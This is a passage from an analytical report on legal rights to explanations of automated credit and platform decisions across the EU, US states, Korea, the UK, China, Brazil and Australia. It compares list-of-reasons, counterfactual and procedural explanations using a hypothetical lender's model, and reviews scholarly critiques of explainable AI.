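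Some people will have to wait much longer for an explanation. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, published by Tech Policy Press, criticises the exemption for systems introduced before the deadline, which lasts unless someone significantly modifies them. A private lender that starts using a model in November 2027 and never redesigns it might never have to explain a decision under Article 86. Replacing a linear regression with boosted trees presumably counts as a significant modification, but it is less clear whether refitting the same kind of model to newer data does.

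The postponement also delays a duty that would make the right easier to use. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. That duty doesn't start until December 2027 either, and people are unlikely to ask for an explanation of a system they don't know about.

Penalties are another weak point. The AI Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of certain provisions, and Article 86 isn't one of them. Member states must still provide penalties for any infringement, but they have more freedom to decide how severe these are.

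### Late standards and missing guidance

A harmonised standard is a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a provider follows one, authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A joint committee of two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, does most of this work for the AI Act, and one of its drafts covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Such a standard could give providers a way to test whether a system is "sufficiently transparent", as Article 13 requires.

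The standards are late, which is a main reason for the postponement. The Commission proposed linking the new deadlines to the standards' completion, but the final regulation has fixed dates. Under its recitals, the Commission should have standards and guidance ready in time. If the standards aren't ready in December 2027, providers will have to comply anyway and work out for themselves how much transparency is sufficient.

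The Commission is also writing guidelines. By July 2026 it had published a draft on which systems count as high-risk, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* by the law firm Paul, Weiss. In November 2025 the Commission listed further guidelines, including some on the requirements for high-risk systems and on the obligations of providers and deployers.

The standards and guidelines may not clarify Article 86. The standards are for providers, but Article 86 requires deployers to give the explanation. The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, but does not name Article 86. Deployers may therefore have to wait for a court to decide what "clear and meaningful" requires.

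### Consumer loans and platform work

For many borrowers, a less famous law matters more. Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive, which the EU adopted in 2023, has applied since 20 November 2026. It covers cases in which a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. The consumer can then request human intervention from the lender, which includes three things:

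- a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision
- the chance to give their own point of view
- a review of both the assessment and the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to solely automated decisions, so a lender can dispute whether an officer's signature takes a decision outside the rule. Article 18(8) avoids that dispute because it covers any creditworthiness assessment that "involves" automated processing, and a refused applicant can use it whether or not an officer looked at the file. The lender must also tell rejected consumers that it used automated processing and that they can ask for a human assessment.

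The directive generally covers consumer credit of up to €100,000 and excludes mortgages. It binds member states rather than private companies, so an applicant has to rely on the national law that implements it. If a country is late in implementing it, the applicant can't enforce the directive directly against a private bank. Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation, so it will probably add little for ordinary consumer loans even after 2027.

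The Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers people who find work through digital platforms, such as drivers and couriers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to implement it. It gives workers the right to an explanation of any decision that an automated system makes or supports, and the platform must provide a contact person to discuss the facts and reasons with them. If the platform suspends or closes an account or refuses payment, it must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. Workers can also ask for a review, and the platform must answer within two weeks.

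These deadlines make the right more practical than the others. A courier who loses an account loses income the same day, and an explanation that arrives after years of litigation would be useless. The directive also requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, that human involvement could have deprived the worker of the right to an explanation, but the directive also covers decisions that a system merely supports.

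### What consumer groups and businesses want

BEUC, which represents more than 40 consumer organisations across Europe, campaigned for Article 86. Its position paper *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) asks the EU for official guidelines on how to apply the article, and for new legislation if guidelines are not enough. BEUC wants companies to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. A company that thinks it owes no explanation should have to give reasons for refusing within a short fixed time. BEUC also wants consumers who learn something suspicious from an explanation to be able to complain to the authorities under Article 85 of the AI Act.

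BEUC also argues that the CJEU's reasoning in Dun & Bradstreet, which derived the content of the explanation from its purpose, applies to Article 86. This is persuasive up to a point, but a GDPR explanation serves a right to contest the decision, and the AI Act gives people no such right against the deployer. They can only complain to an authority about a breach of the Act. The wording also differs, although BEUC describes it as the same. Both texts use the word "meaningful", but the GDPR refers to the logic involved and the AI Act to the main elements of the decision.

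BEUC wants an explanation to reveal breaches of the AI Act, such as biased data, poor validation or a lack of human oversight. It is hard to read all of that into "the main elements of the decision". A refused applicant could reasonably expect to learn that a missed payment was decisive, but not how the lender validated its model. BEUC is right that a complaint is difficult to write without information, but it may be better to let people complain on modest grounds and have the authority, which can demand the documents, look for the breach.

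In their disputes, the credit agencies SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet both argued against giving detailed explanations on the grounds that their methods were trade secrets. SCHUFA added that it wasn't the one making decisions. The CJEU rejected that argument and gave trade secrecy limited weight. Companies have a real interest in keeping a formula from competitors and from customers who might game it. But an explanation can be useful without containing the formula, and the rulings encourage agencies to look for such explanations.

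FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, describes the delay as a way to have standards, guidelines and authorities in place before enforcement begins. The digital rights network EDRi, in *AI Omnibus deal*, calls the process a vehicle for deregulation and argues that the Commission should have supported the law with guidance and resources instead of reopening it. By contrast, the legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and the changes "more cosmetic than real", because they mostly buy time.

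## Reasons, notices and appeals in other countries' law

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Most newer laws outside the European Union instead require an explanation of how an automated system reached its result, usually with some way to appeal. Australia's new rule requires only a general statement in a privacy policy.

### Specific reasons for a refusal

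The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending and imposes a duty to give reasons, which makes discrimination harder to hide. The Act applies to anyone who regularly makes credit decisions. Under Regulation B, which implements it, a lender has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If the lender refuses, it must either include its reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them within 60 days. The duty is the same whether a model or a loan officer made the decision, so a lender can't avoid it by having a person sign off on a model's decision.

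The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. Under Regulation B, it isn't enough for a lender to cite its internal standards or to tell applicants that they failed to reach the qualifying score. The invented lender therefore couldn't just write that the applicant scored 0.50 and needed 0.65.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for most of these rules, gives its official interpretations of the regulation in *Supplement I to Part 1002* (2014). Under these interpretations, there is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out any principal reason. So a letter that mentioned only the applicant's high card use would break the law, even though nothing in it was false.

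Regulation B includes sample letters with a checklist of common reasons. According to the notes to these forms, reproduced by CustomsMobile, a lender whose real reason isn't on the checklist can't tick the closest one instead. For example, a lender that considers only bank references has to write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

But the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A letter that lists "income, missed payment, card use" could be enough, even though it doesn't mention that paying down the card wouldn't have changed the decision. ECOA also gives applicants no right to have a person reconsider the refusal, but they can sue for damages if the lender breaks the rules.

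A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, helps when the data are wrong. If a lender refuses an application because of a credit agency's report, it must name the agency, disclose any credit score it used, and list the main factors that lowered that score. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it, such as a missed payment that belongs to someone with the same name. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*, lenders must also give notice when they rely on information from certain other third parties or from an affiliated company.

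### From a score to a list of reasons

Traditional credit models are scorecards, which award points for each feature and add them up. The official interpretations describe two acceptable ways to select reasons from such a score:

- Compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average points of people who passed, but only just, and report the largest shortfalls.
- Make the same comparison with the average of all applicants.

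Any other method is acceptable if its results are substantially similar to those of either method.

The invented lender's model has no separate points for income and missed payments, because 0.20 of the score depends on both. Shapley values can replace the points, with each comparison group as the reference. If all eight profiles are equally common, the applicants who only just pass have a missed payment and high card use but not low income, and they score 0.70. The refused applicant differs from them only in income, so low income gets the full −0.20 and is the only reason. When the reference is all applicants, the missed payment counts most, at −0.105, followed by low income at −0.075 and card use at −0.070.

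The lender also has to decide who counts as having only just passed. If it includes everyone who scored up to 0.76, the missed payment comes first at −0.14, low income follows at −0.10, and card use drops off the list because everyone in the comparison group has high card use too. All three lists name only factors that the model scored. The rules thus require accuracy but let the lender choose the reference profile, which determines which reason comes first.

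### Which US guidance on AI still stands

The CFPB had published two circulars on how these rules apply to modern models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that lenders must give specific reasons even if they use complex algorithms, and that a model's opacity does not excuse them from doing so. A footnote added that post-hoc explainers only approximate a model, so a lender must be able to validate their accuracy, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. Circular 2023-03 warned lenders against relying on the sample checklist when their real reasons were more specific or came from unusual data, such as where a customer shops.

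The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation* page reports that the bureau withdrew 67 documents that day, mainly because its policy was now to avoid issuing guidance, and that it didn't question their content in its notice.

The withdrawn circulars interpreted the law and didn't create new duties. ECOA, Regulation B and the official interpretations remain, and none of them makes an exception for complicated models. The Federal Reserve also has its own version of Regulation B, which was still in the eCFR, the government's online code, in July 2026 under the title *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*. The withdrawal removed the CFPB's explicit position that an explainer needs validation. An applicant can still argue that an inaccurate explainer produces inaccurate reasons,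 but can no longer cite current CFPB guidance to support the argument.

### California: an account of the system, and a way out

California's privacy agency has written rules on automated decision-making technology, which businesses must follow from January 1, 2027. The rules cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare.

A system falls under the rules only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that this means deciding without human involvement. Human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. If a lender's loan officers meet all three conditions, the rules don't apply to its model. None of the conditions concerns how often reviewers catch mistakes,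 so the trusting officer from the earlier example, who follows 90% of wrong advice, might well satisfy them.

Before using the system, the business must give people a notice that covers, among other things, which categories of their data affect the output, how the business uses that output, and what happens if they opt out. Afterwards, they can ask how the system processed their data to produce its output, what that output was, and how the business used it in the decision. An answer to these questions comes closer to a full account than an American credit notice, because a list of factors wouldn't explain how the system processed them.

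The business must also let people opt out in favour of another process, or let them appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. Exceptions include some hiring and admissions systems that work as intended and don't unlawfully discriminate.

The rules probably won't help many refused borrowers, even though lending is on California's list of significant decisions. They apply only to businesses covered by the California Consumer Privacy Act. Zweifel-Keegan puts the Act's revenue threshold at about $28 million, although a smaller company is covered if it handles the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing data. More importantly, the Act exempts personal information governed by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal law on financial privacy. This includes most of what people tell a lender when they apply for a personal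 loan, so the data behind an ordinary loan refusal will usually be exempt.

### Colorado: what replaced the 2024 act

In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by high-risk AI systems, but it never took effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), signed on May 14, repealed its provisions and replaced them with narrower ones, which apply to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a pending lawsuit by xAI could delay the new law, but in late November Zweifel-Keegan still gave January 1 as the start date.

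Colorado's law covers lending, employment, housing, education, insurance, healthcare and essential public services, with exemptions for many insurers and healthcare organisations. A system only has to "materially influence" a decision to be covered, which means its output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. Adding a loan officer to the process therefore doesn't take a model outside the law as easily as it does in California.

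Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the organisation must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. It must also explain how to find out the system's name, its developer, and the kinds and sources of data it used. The statute doesn't require reasons, so the invented lender could comply by writing that it refused the loan mainly because of a score from its credit model, and explaining how to find out those details about the model.

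People can have factual errors corrected and can ask for human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". They can't demand the correction of a prediction or a score. Suppose a model gives a refused applicant a 50% chance of repaying, when 70% of similar people repay. If every recorded fact is true, the applicant has no factual error to correct and can only ask for a review and hope that the reviewer notices the wrong prediction.

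The statute requires reviewers to consider the primary evidence and not "default to the system output". They must also have enough information to understand the principal factors behind that output. This entitles the reviewer, but not the applicant, to the model's main reasons.

### The attorney general's draft rules

Colorado's attorney general must adopt detailed rules by January 1, 2027, and has proposed to close this gap. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft published on August 11, would require each notice to give the principal reasons for the decision specifically and accurately. If a score was a principal reason, the notice would have to disclose the score and the data behind it. An organisation that can't accurately explain why its system influenced a decision would not meet these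 requirements.

That last provision would be the most direct requirement of faithfulness in any of these laws. A lender couldn't defend itself by saying that its supplier provides no explainer. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* observes that the draft goes well beyond the statute, which could invite a legal challenge. The attorney general can reply that the legislature told him to clarify the notices so that people receive "meaningful and understandable information".

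The draft requires less detail. Under it, "credit score and length of employment" would count as specific reasons, and so would even "health condition information". Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill's comment on the rules, argues that people can't object effectively until they have identified the grounds of a decision and investigated what may be wrong. Someone told only that a decision was based on "health condition information" would struggle to do that.

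The department revised its draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects to the revised version on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce. One objection is to a presumption that a system influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw the system's output and the decision matched it. Crenshaw argues that this confuses correlation with causation, since a reviewer can reach the same conclusion independently.

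He is right that agreement doesn't prove influence. The discerning and sceptical loan officers in the earlier example both agree with the model 70% of the time. But organisations could rebut the presumption with evidence of independent review, which only they have. Without the presumption, a refused applicant would have to prove how a loan officer reached the decision.

The Chamber also opposes giving people their scores on request, because competitors or fraudsters might use them to reconstruct the model. A single score of 0.50 reveals very little about a formula, though thousands of scores together could reveal much more. Consumer groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), asked for stronger rules at the same hearing.

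Lenders have overlapping state and federal duties. Under the August draft, a federal credit notice would count as the Colorado notice if the lender sends it within 30 days and adds the information about the system and the applicant's rights. The American Financial Services Association (AFSA, 2026) welcomed this approach. A refused applicant in Colorado would receive reasons under federal law and a route to human review under state law in the same letter.

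Enforcement of the Colorado law is weaker than under ECOA. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 he must usually give organisations 60 days to correct a fixable violation. According to Crenshaw, the department plans to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Connecticut's Senate Bill 5, which lawmakers took up in 2026, also requires employers to state the principal reasons for an adverse automated decision and how much the system's output contributed to it, according to *AI Regulatory Roundup* (2026).

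### Explanation and review in Asia, Britain and Brazil

South Korea has three relevant laws, all in force. Article 36-2 of the Credit Information Act, which has applied since August 2020, is the most useful to a borrower. It lets people ask a lender or credit agency for the result of an automated credit assessment, its main criteria, and an outline of the data used. They can also submit information in their favour, have wrong data corrected, and ask for a new calculation. The refused applicant could use these rights to find the namesake's missed payment, have it removed, and get the score of 0.76.

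Article 37-2 of Korea's Personal Information Protection Act has covered fully automated decisions since March 2024. People can ask for an explanation or a human review, and in some cases can refuse a decision that seriously affects their rights. Organisations must publish their criteria and procedures in advance.

The third law, the AI Basic Act, has applied since January 22, 2026, and counts loan screening as a high-impact use. Article 34 requires companies that offer such systems to have a plan for explaining the results and the main criteria, as far as this is technically feasible. ECOA has no such qualification, so an American lender can't lawfully refuse people using a model that can't yield accurate reasons. A Korean company could argue that the AI Basic Act doesn't require an explanation when nobody knows how to produce one, but it would still owe the borrower an explanation under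 the credit law.

The United Kingdom kept the EU's data-protection rules when it left, but has since loosened those on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 5, 2026. Organisations can now make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement on most lawful grounds, unless the decisions use specially protected data, such as health records. They must inform people about these decisions and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention.

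British law also keeps the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's highest court has interpreted the same phrase as a right to an explanation of the procedure actually applied, but British courts have to consider that ruling only if they think it relevant. A British applicant therefore has a good argument for a faithful explanation but, unlike an Austrian applicant, cannot be certain of the right to one.

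China's Personal Information Protection Law has been in force since November 1, 2021, and expressly counts the automated assessment of someone's credit status as automated decision-making. Article 24 requires automated decisions to be transparent and their results to be fair. A person whose rights are majorly affected by such a decision can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made solely by automated means. The article doesn't specify what the explanation must contain.

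In Brazil, Article 20 of the General Data Protection Law (LGPD), in force since 2020, gives people a right to have solely automated decisions reviewed, including ones about their credit profile. On request, organisations must provide clear and adequate information about the criteria and procedures they used. If an organisation refuses because of trade secrets, the data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination, a sensible way to protect a formula while still allowing scrutiny. But the review doesn't have to involve a human, because the president vetoed that requirement in 2019, so a lender could in principle review a refusal by running the same model again.

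Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 would fill that gap for high-risk AI systems by giving people the rights to an explanation, to contest a decision and to human review. The Senate approved the bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies.

### Australia: a line in the privacy policy

Australia's 2024 amendments to its Privacy Act include rules on automated decisions that apply from December 10, 2026. The rules cover organisations that use a computer program and personal information to make decisions that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. They also cover organisations whose programs do something "substantially and directly related" to such a decision, so a lender whose officers approve each result is still covered if the program's score plays a substantial part.

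The organisation's privacy policy has to state the kinds of personal information these programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone, and the kinds they help people make. The invented lender could comply with two sentences, one listing income, payment history and card use and the other stating that a program decides loan applications. Every customer would see the same text, so the refused applicant wouldn't learn their score, the reasons for it, or whether the program had made a mistake about them.

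Such a notice can still help journalists, regulators and consumer groups, who otherwise may not know which companies to investigate. In 2023 the Australian government agreed that people should also be able to ask how automated decisions about them are made, but the 2024 amendments didn't include that right.

### Which laws require accuracy

Of the laws in force, US credit law has the clearest requirement. Lenders must accurately describe the factors they considered or scored. Colorado's draft rules would extend a similar duty to other sectors, but the state's statute doesn't mention accuracy in its notice requirements.

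The other laws mostly leave the duty to be accurate implicit. California requires an account of how the system processed a person's data, so an account of some other process wouldn't qualify. Brazil's LGPD has a general principle that information must be clear and precise. The British, Chinese and Korean laws require transparency or meaningful information, from which a court could derive the duty. Australia's duty concerns a company's general practices, so a privacy policy can be accurate without explaining any decision.

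A lender that lies about its reasons would probably break some law in each of these countries. The difference matters for honest mistakes, such as when a lender trusts a surrogate and sends out reasons the model never used. Regulation B excuses inadvertent mechanical, electronic or clerical errors if the lender had reasonable procedures to avoid them. This defence should not cover an unfaithful explainer, because choosing an approximate method is a decision, not a clerical error. Under the laws that require only "clear" or "meaningful" information, the same lender would have a much better chance of arguing that it had complied.

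| Law | Trigger | Recipient | Content | Remedy | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: ECOA and Regulation B | Refusal of credit or another adverse credit decision | The applicant, automatically or on request | Specific and accurate principal reasons | Lawsuit for damages; disputes over credit reports under a separate law | In force since the 1970s |
| California: automated decision rules | Significant decision without human involvement | People facing such a decision; more for those who ask | How the system works, how it processed the person's data, its output and use | Opt-out or human appeal, with exceptions | January 1, 2027 |
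| Colorado: SB 26-189 | Adverse decision that a system materially influenced | The person affected, within 30 days | The decision and the system's role; draft rules add accurate principal reasons | Correction of facts; human review where commercially reasonable | January 1, 2027 |
| South Korea: Credit Information Act | Automated credit assessment | The person who asks | Result, main criteria, outline of data | Correction and a new calculation | In force since August 2020 |
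| South Korea: Personal Information Protection Act | Fully automated decision | The person who asks; criteria published for all | Explanation of the decision | Human review; refusal in some cases | In force since March 2024 |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | High-impact AI, including loan screening | People affected by the system | Results and main criteria, as far as technically feasible | Enforcement by the government | In force since January 22, 2026 |
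| UK: Articles 15 and 22A–22D | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | The person affected; more on request | Information about the decision and the logic involved | Comment, human intervention, contesting | Current version in force since February 5, 2026 |
| China: Personal Information Protection Law | Automated decision with a major effect | The person who asks | An explanation, content unspecified | Refusal of solely automated decisions | In force since November 1, 2021 |
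| Brazil: LGPD | Solely automated decision that affects someone's interests | The person who asks | Criteria and procedures | Review, not necessarily by a human | In force since 2020 |
| Brazil: Bill 2338/2023 | High-risk AI system | The person affected | Explanation of the decision | Contesting and human review | Bill; passed by the Senate in December 2024 |
| Australia: Privacy Act | Program that makes or substantially contributes to significant decisions | Everyone, through the privacy policy | Kinds of data and decisions | No right to an individual explanation or review | December 10, 2026 |

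## Whether today's explainers can meet the legal demands

Most of these laws let the hypothetical lender choose what kind of explanation to send. The choice matters a great deal to the refused applicant, even if every letter the lender considers sending is true.

### Three letters to the refused applicant

The lender could send a list of principal reasons, here in the order of the Shapley values against a faultless applicant:

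> We have refused your application. The principal reasons are a missed payment on your credit record, your high credit card use and your low income.

It could send a counterfactual:

> We have refused your application because you scored 0.50 and we require 0.65. You would have scored 0.76 without the missed payment, or 0.70 with a higher income, and we would have approved the loan in either case.

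Or it could describe the procedure and the data:

> A computer program refused your application, and no member of staff took part. It used three facts: the low income on your application form, and the missed payment and high card use in a credit agency's report. The score starts at 0.90. The program subtracts 0.06 for a missed payment, 0.14 for high card use, and another 0.20 for a low income combined with a missed payment. You scored 0.50, and we require 0.65.

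| | List of reasons | Counterfactual | Procedure and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True of the model?** | Yes for the score, but card use made no difference to the decision | Yes, exactly | Yes, exactly |
| **Helps correct the data?** | Names all three facts, but not their sources | Names the two facts that could change the decision | Names all three facts and their sources |
| **Helps get a loan later?** | Misleads, because paying down the card gives 0.64 | Yes, while the model and threshold stay the same | Yes, after some arithmetic |
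| **Helps challenge a refusal based on correct data?** | Hardly | Hardly | A little, because the applicant can criticise the rule itself |

All three are weakest in the last row. If 70% of people with this profile repay, the refusal is wrong by the lender's own standard, but the applicant could not learn this from any of the letters.

US credit law requires something like the list of reasons. The list would satisfy that law even though it could mislead the applicant, because lenders needn't explain how a factor affected the decision. The same list would probably fail under the GDPR, since it names the applicant's data without describing how the program used them. The counterfactual follows the CJEU's suggestion in Dun & Bradstreet. The account of procedure and data comes closest to what the GDPR, California's rules and Article 86 of the AI Act describe. But the Consumer Credit Directive also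 requires lenders to explain the risks of automated processing, and none of these explanations mentions any risks. To explain them honestly, a lender would tell the applicant how often the program is wrong about people like them.

For a model this small, the lender could easily fit the account of the procedure, the list of reasons and the counterfactual on one page, and add that lower card use alone wouldn't have helped. If the model had four hundred boosted trees, the lender couldn't describe the calculation in a paragraph. The account of the procedure would be reduced to a list of data and some general remarks, and the list of reasons would depend on an explainer's settings and perhaps on random samples. Only the counterfactual would still be exact, because the lender could check it by running the model once.

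The invented model has only two minimal changes that would get the loan approved, and the letter gives both. Any recording error that caused the refusal must therefore involve one of the two facts in the letter. On real credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than a hundred counterfactuals per person. A lender that picks two of them can't assure the applicant that any such error involves the facts in the letter, so it should also send the applicant's file.

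### Counterfactuals after Dun & Bradstreet

Langenbucher argues that counterfactuals fit the CJEU's reading of the GDPR, because an average consumer can understand them and they don't reveal the formula. They also tell consumers what they could do about their score, which is often what consumers most want to know. Some agencies may not need special explanation software. According to Langenbucher, SCHUFA relies on simple, interpretable models to show consumers how each component affects their score.

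Langenbucher acknowledges that counterfactual explanations have drawbacks. In an example from a textbook by Christoph Molnar, a model gives a woman a 24.2% chance of getting the credit score she wants, and a program looks for changes that would raise it above 50%. Some of its suggestions are practical, such as a shorter loan. But of the ten best counterfactuals, seven change her job to skilled work, seven lower her age, and four change her sex to male.

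The suggestion "become a man" is useless as advice, but it may be the most valuable evidence on the list because it suggests that the model treats women differently. A lender that removed impossible suggestions to make its letters more practical would also remove this evidence. A sensible compromise would be to send the applicant the practical suggestions and keep the full list for the supervisory authority.

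A small change to the model may also invalidate a counterfactual. Suppose the invented lender raises its threshold to 0.72. An applicant who has meanwhile found better-paid work scores 0.70 and gets another refusal, although the letter was true when the lender sent it. A law could address this by requiring lenders to honour their counterfactuals for a fixed period.

Courts may also struggle with counterfactual explanations. Langenbucher doubts that judges have the technical expertise to tell whether a lender has manipulated its counterfactuals, and expects they will need independent experts. Mansi, Karusala and Riedl (2025), in *Legally-Informed Explainable AI*, cite research in which judges found counterfactuals unintuitive and of limited help in understanding a case.

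### What legal experts found missing

Fresz and colleagues compared explainers with the requirements of several areas of law, including company directors' duties, data protection, and product safety and liability. They argue that no single method will do for all of these areas, because each needs explanations with different properties. They also argue that current methods don't fully provide the properties needed, especially correctness and an estimate of how confident one can be in the explanation.

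This is a fair criticism of the list of reasons. When the lender estimated Shapley values from 100 past customers, about one run in three ranked card use above income, and a letter would not normally mention this. The criticism applies much less to a counterfactual that the lender has checked by running the model.

*The explanation dialogues* reports how legal experts assessed explanations of a model's predictions. The researchers contacted about thirty academics and practitioners who specialise in the GDPR and automated decisions. Nine completed a questionnaire, and six follow-up interviews lasted about half an hour each. The experts answered the questionnaire as if they were a bank's in-house legal adviser, judging explanations meant for an ordinary customer. The model was a random forest that was right in 81.5% of cases.

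Every expert saw a global SHAP chart, which showed how much each feature mattered across all customers. Each also saw two of three local explanations: a SHAP chart for the individual customer, counterfactuals from a program called DiCE, and a pair of rules from a method called LORE. One LORE rule described why the model had refused the customer, and the other what would have led to approval.

The global chart did worst. The experts complained that it contained nothing about the customer's own case, and some wanted to know about the training data and the score that counted as high-risk. The local SHAP chart confused many of them, and one asked for plain text instead. The experts were evenly divided on whether it would help a customer contest a refusal. A small majority thought the DiCE counterfactuals would help a customer do so, but most didn't think they would let a customer check whether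 the decision was lawful and fair. Only four experts rated LORE, and they disagreed widely. They wanted to know how changes other than the suggested one would affect the result.

In the interviews, two experts stressed that the explanations lacked a justification. The explanations showed how the model reached its result, but not why that was a good or lawful reason to refuse someone. Others asked for plain language alongside the charts, and one asked for a layered explanation, with more detail for readers who want it.

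Each expert judged explanations for two refused customers, one the model had correctly classed as high-risk and one it had misclassified. Their answers hardly differed between the two cases. One expert explained that how the model worked mattered, not the result. That attitude suits a check of legal compliance, but the misclassified customer would presumably care a great deal about the result.

Nine experts can't represent the legal profession, and the researchers don't claim that they do. The experts also answered before the CJEU decided Dun & Bradstreet, a ruling that might have made them more favourable to counterfactuals. Still, their main complaint is hard to dismiss, because many of these specialists found the explanations difficult to follow.

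### Whether the law needs a justification instead

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, turns the experts' complaint into a general argument about credit scoring:

1. "Explanation" is a technical term that arose from the needs of AI developers.
2. Consumers need knowledge they can act on, so that they can understand the system and protect their interests.
3. The raw output of an explainer, or a bare statement that the lender used AI, doesn't give them that knowledge.

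He concludes that the right to an explanation must include a legal justification and is a "regulatory fiction" without one. The justification consists of the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument that connects them to the decision.

The argument about developers is the weakest part. Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals with affected people in mind, and a method's origin doesn't determine its uses. It is hard to deny that consumers need usable knowledge, and the CJEU reasoned similarly. Górski is also right that an applicant can do little with raw output such as "missed payment: −0.16", and he cites studies in which even lawyers didn't know how to interpret LIME and SHAP. But the counterfactual letter isn't raw output. Górski himself gives the example of an applicant who learns that the lender would have approved someone aged 50 or younger,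 and he accepts that this evidence of age discrimination could be useful in court. So the three premises don't show that explanations are useless without a justification.

Górski's comparison with judges is more persuasive. We expect judges to give reasons that others can examine, however they first arrived at the result, but not to describe their brain activity. Polish courts rarely depart from expert opinions, but a judgment can't simply state that an expert has decided the matter. He thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should have to meet the same standard.

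In the loan example, the lender would have to justify the refusal by giving grounds for believing that this applicant's chance of repaying is below 65%. If it checked its own records, it would find that 70% of similar borrowers had repaid. The duty to justify would thus expose a mistake that a perfectly faithful explanation of the model leaves hidden.

Górski describes a justification as external and persuasive, and suggests that a language model could write it, with a layer of logical rules to guard against false statements. But a program that looks for good arguments for a decision already made may well find some that played no part in it. The justification would then be plausible but unfaithful, and it would fail the CJEU's requirement to describe what the company "actually applied". The applicant should therefore get a justification in addition to a faithful explanation, and the lender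 should have to withdraw the refusal if it can't write the justification.

### The charge of false reassurance

Explanations might even do harm by making people accept decisions they ought to contest. *A Procedural Sedative* (Metikoš, 2025) makes this criticism of the right to an explanation as the CJEU interpreted it in Dun & Bradstreet.

Metikoš argues that the GDPR and the court give people a right to an explanation, but not to an accurate one. In the court's view, people need an intelligible explanation rather than a mathematical formula. Companies therefore write and select the explanations themselves, though they have an interest in not being held to account. Their methods can be unreliable for opaque models, and outsiders who lack the technical details can't check the result. Customers may then get a letter that calms them without helping them contest anything.

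That sentence goes too far, because the court required companies to describe the procedure they actually applied. But people have no way to find out whether a company has done so. An authority or a judge can examine the disputed information when a company claims secrecy, but Metikoš warns that these bodies are already overwhelmed and that companies could use the procedure to delay. This worry is reasonable, given that CK spent years in court over a €10 phone contract.

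The claim that explanations calm people is a prediction about behaviour. Metikoš points to research on procedural justice, which finds that people can value a fair-seeming procedure even when it has no effect on the outcome. Experiments have also found that explanations made people follow an AI's advice more often. This gives the claim some support, but the people in those experiments were making decisions rather than being subject to them. A direct test would give only some refused applicants an explanation, then compare how often each group contested wrong refusals and correct ones.

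Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, worry more about governments and companies than about individuals. They argue that laws demand explainability without defining it, companies sell unfinished tools to meet the demand, and everyone can then claim to have met the requirement. They make an exception for US credit law, which they consider workable because it covers a narrow activity and, as they read it, excludes any model whose main factors the lender can't isolate. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) adds that people and machines could use explanations to manipulate the people who read them, and urges policymakers to look for other ways to achieve the legal purposes of giving reasons.

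### What imperfect reasons can still do

Applicants can spot an error in their data, such as a missed payment that isn't theirs, without understanding the model. One expert in *The explanation dialogues* said counterfactuals let customers check whether the bank had entered their data correctly. Another thought customers could contest a refusal even without understanding the SHAP chart, because they would know where to inquire further.

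Access to the file would also reveal the wrong entry, but explanations become more useful as files get longer. If the lender holds 300 facts about an applicant, an explanation that names five shows the applicant where to start looking. An explainer can help in this way without being perfect. Suppose 100 people are refused loans because of a false entry in their files, and the explainer names that entry for 60 of them. Those 60 are much more likely to spot the mistake than they would be with no explanation, and the other 40 can still ask for the whole file.

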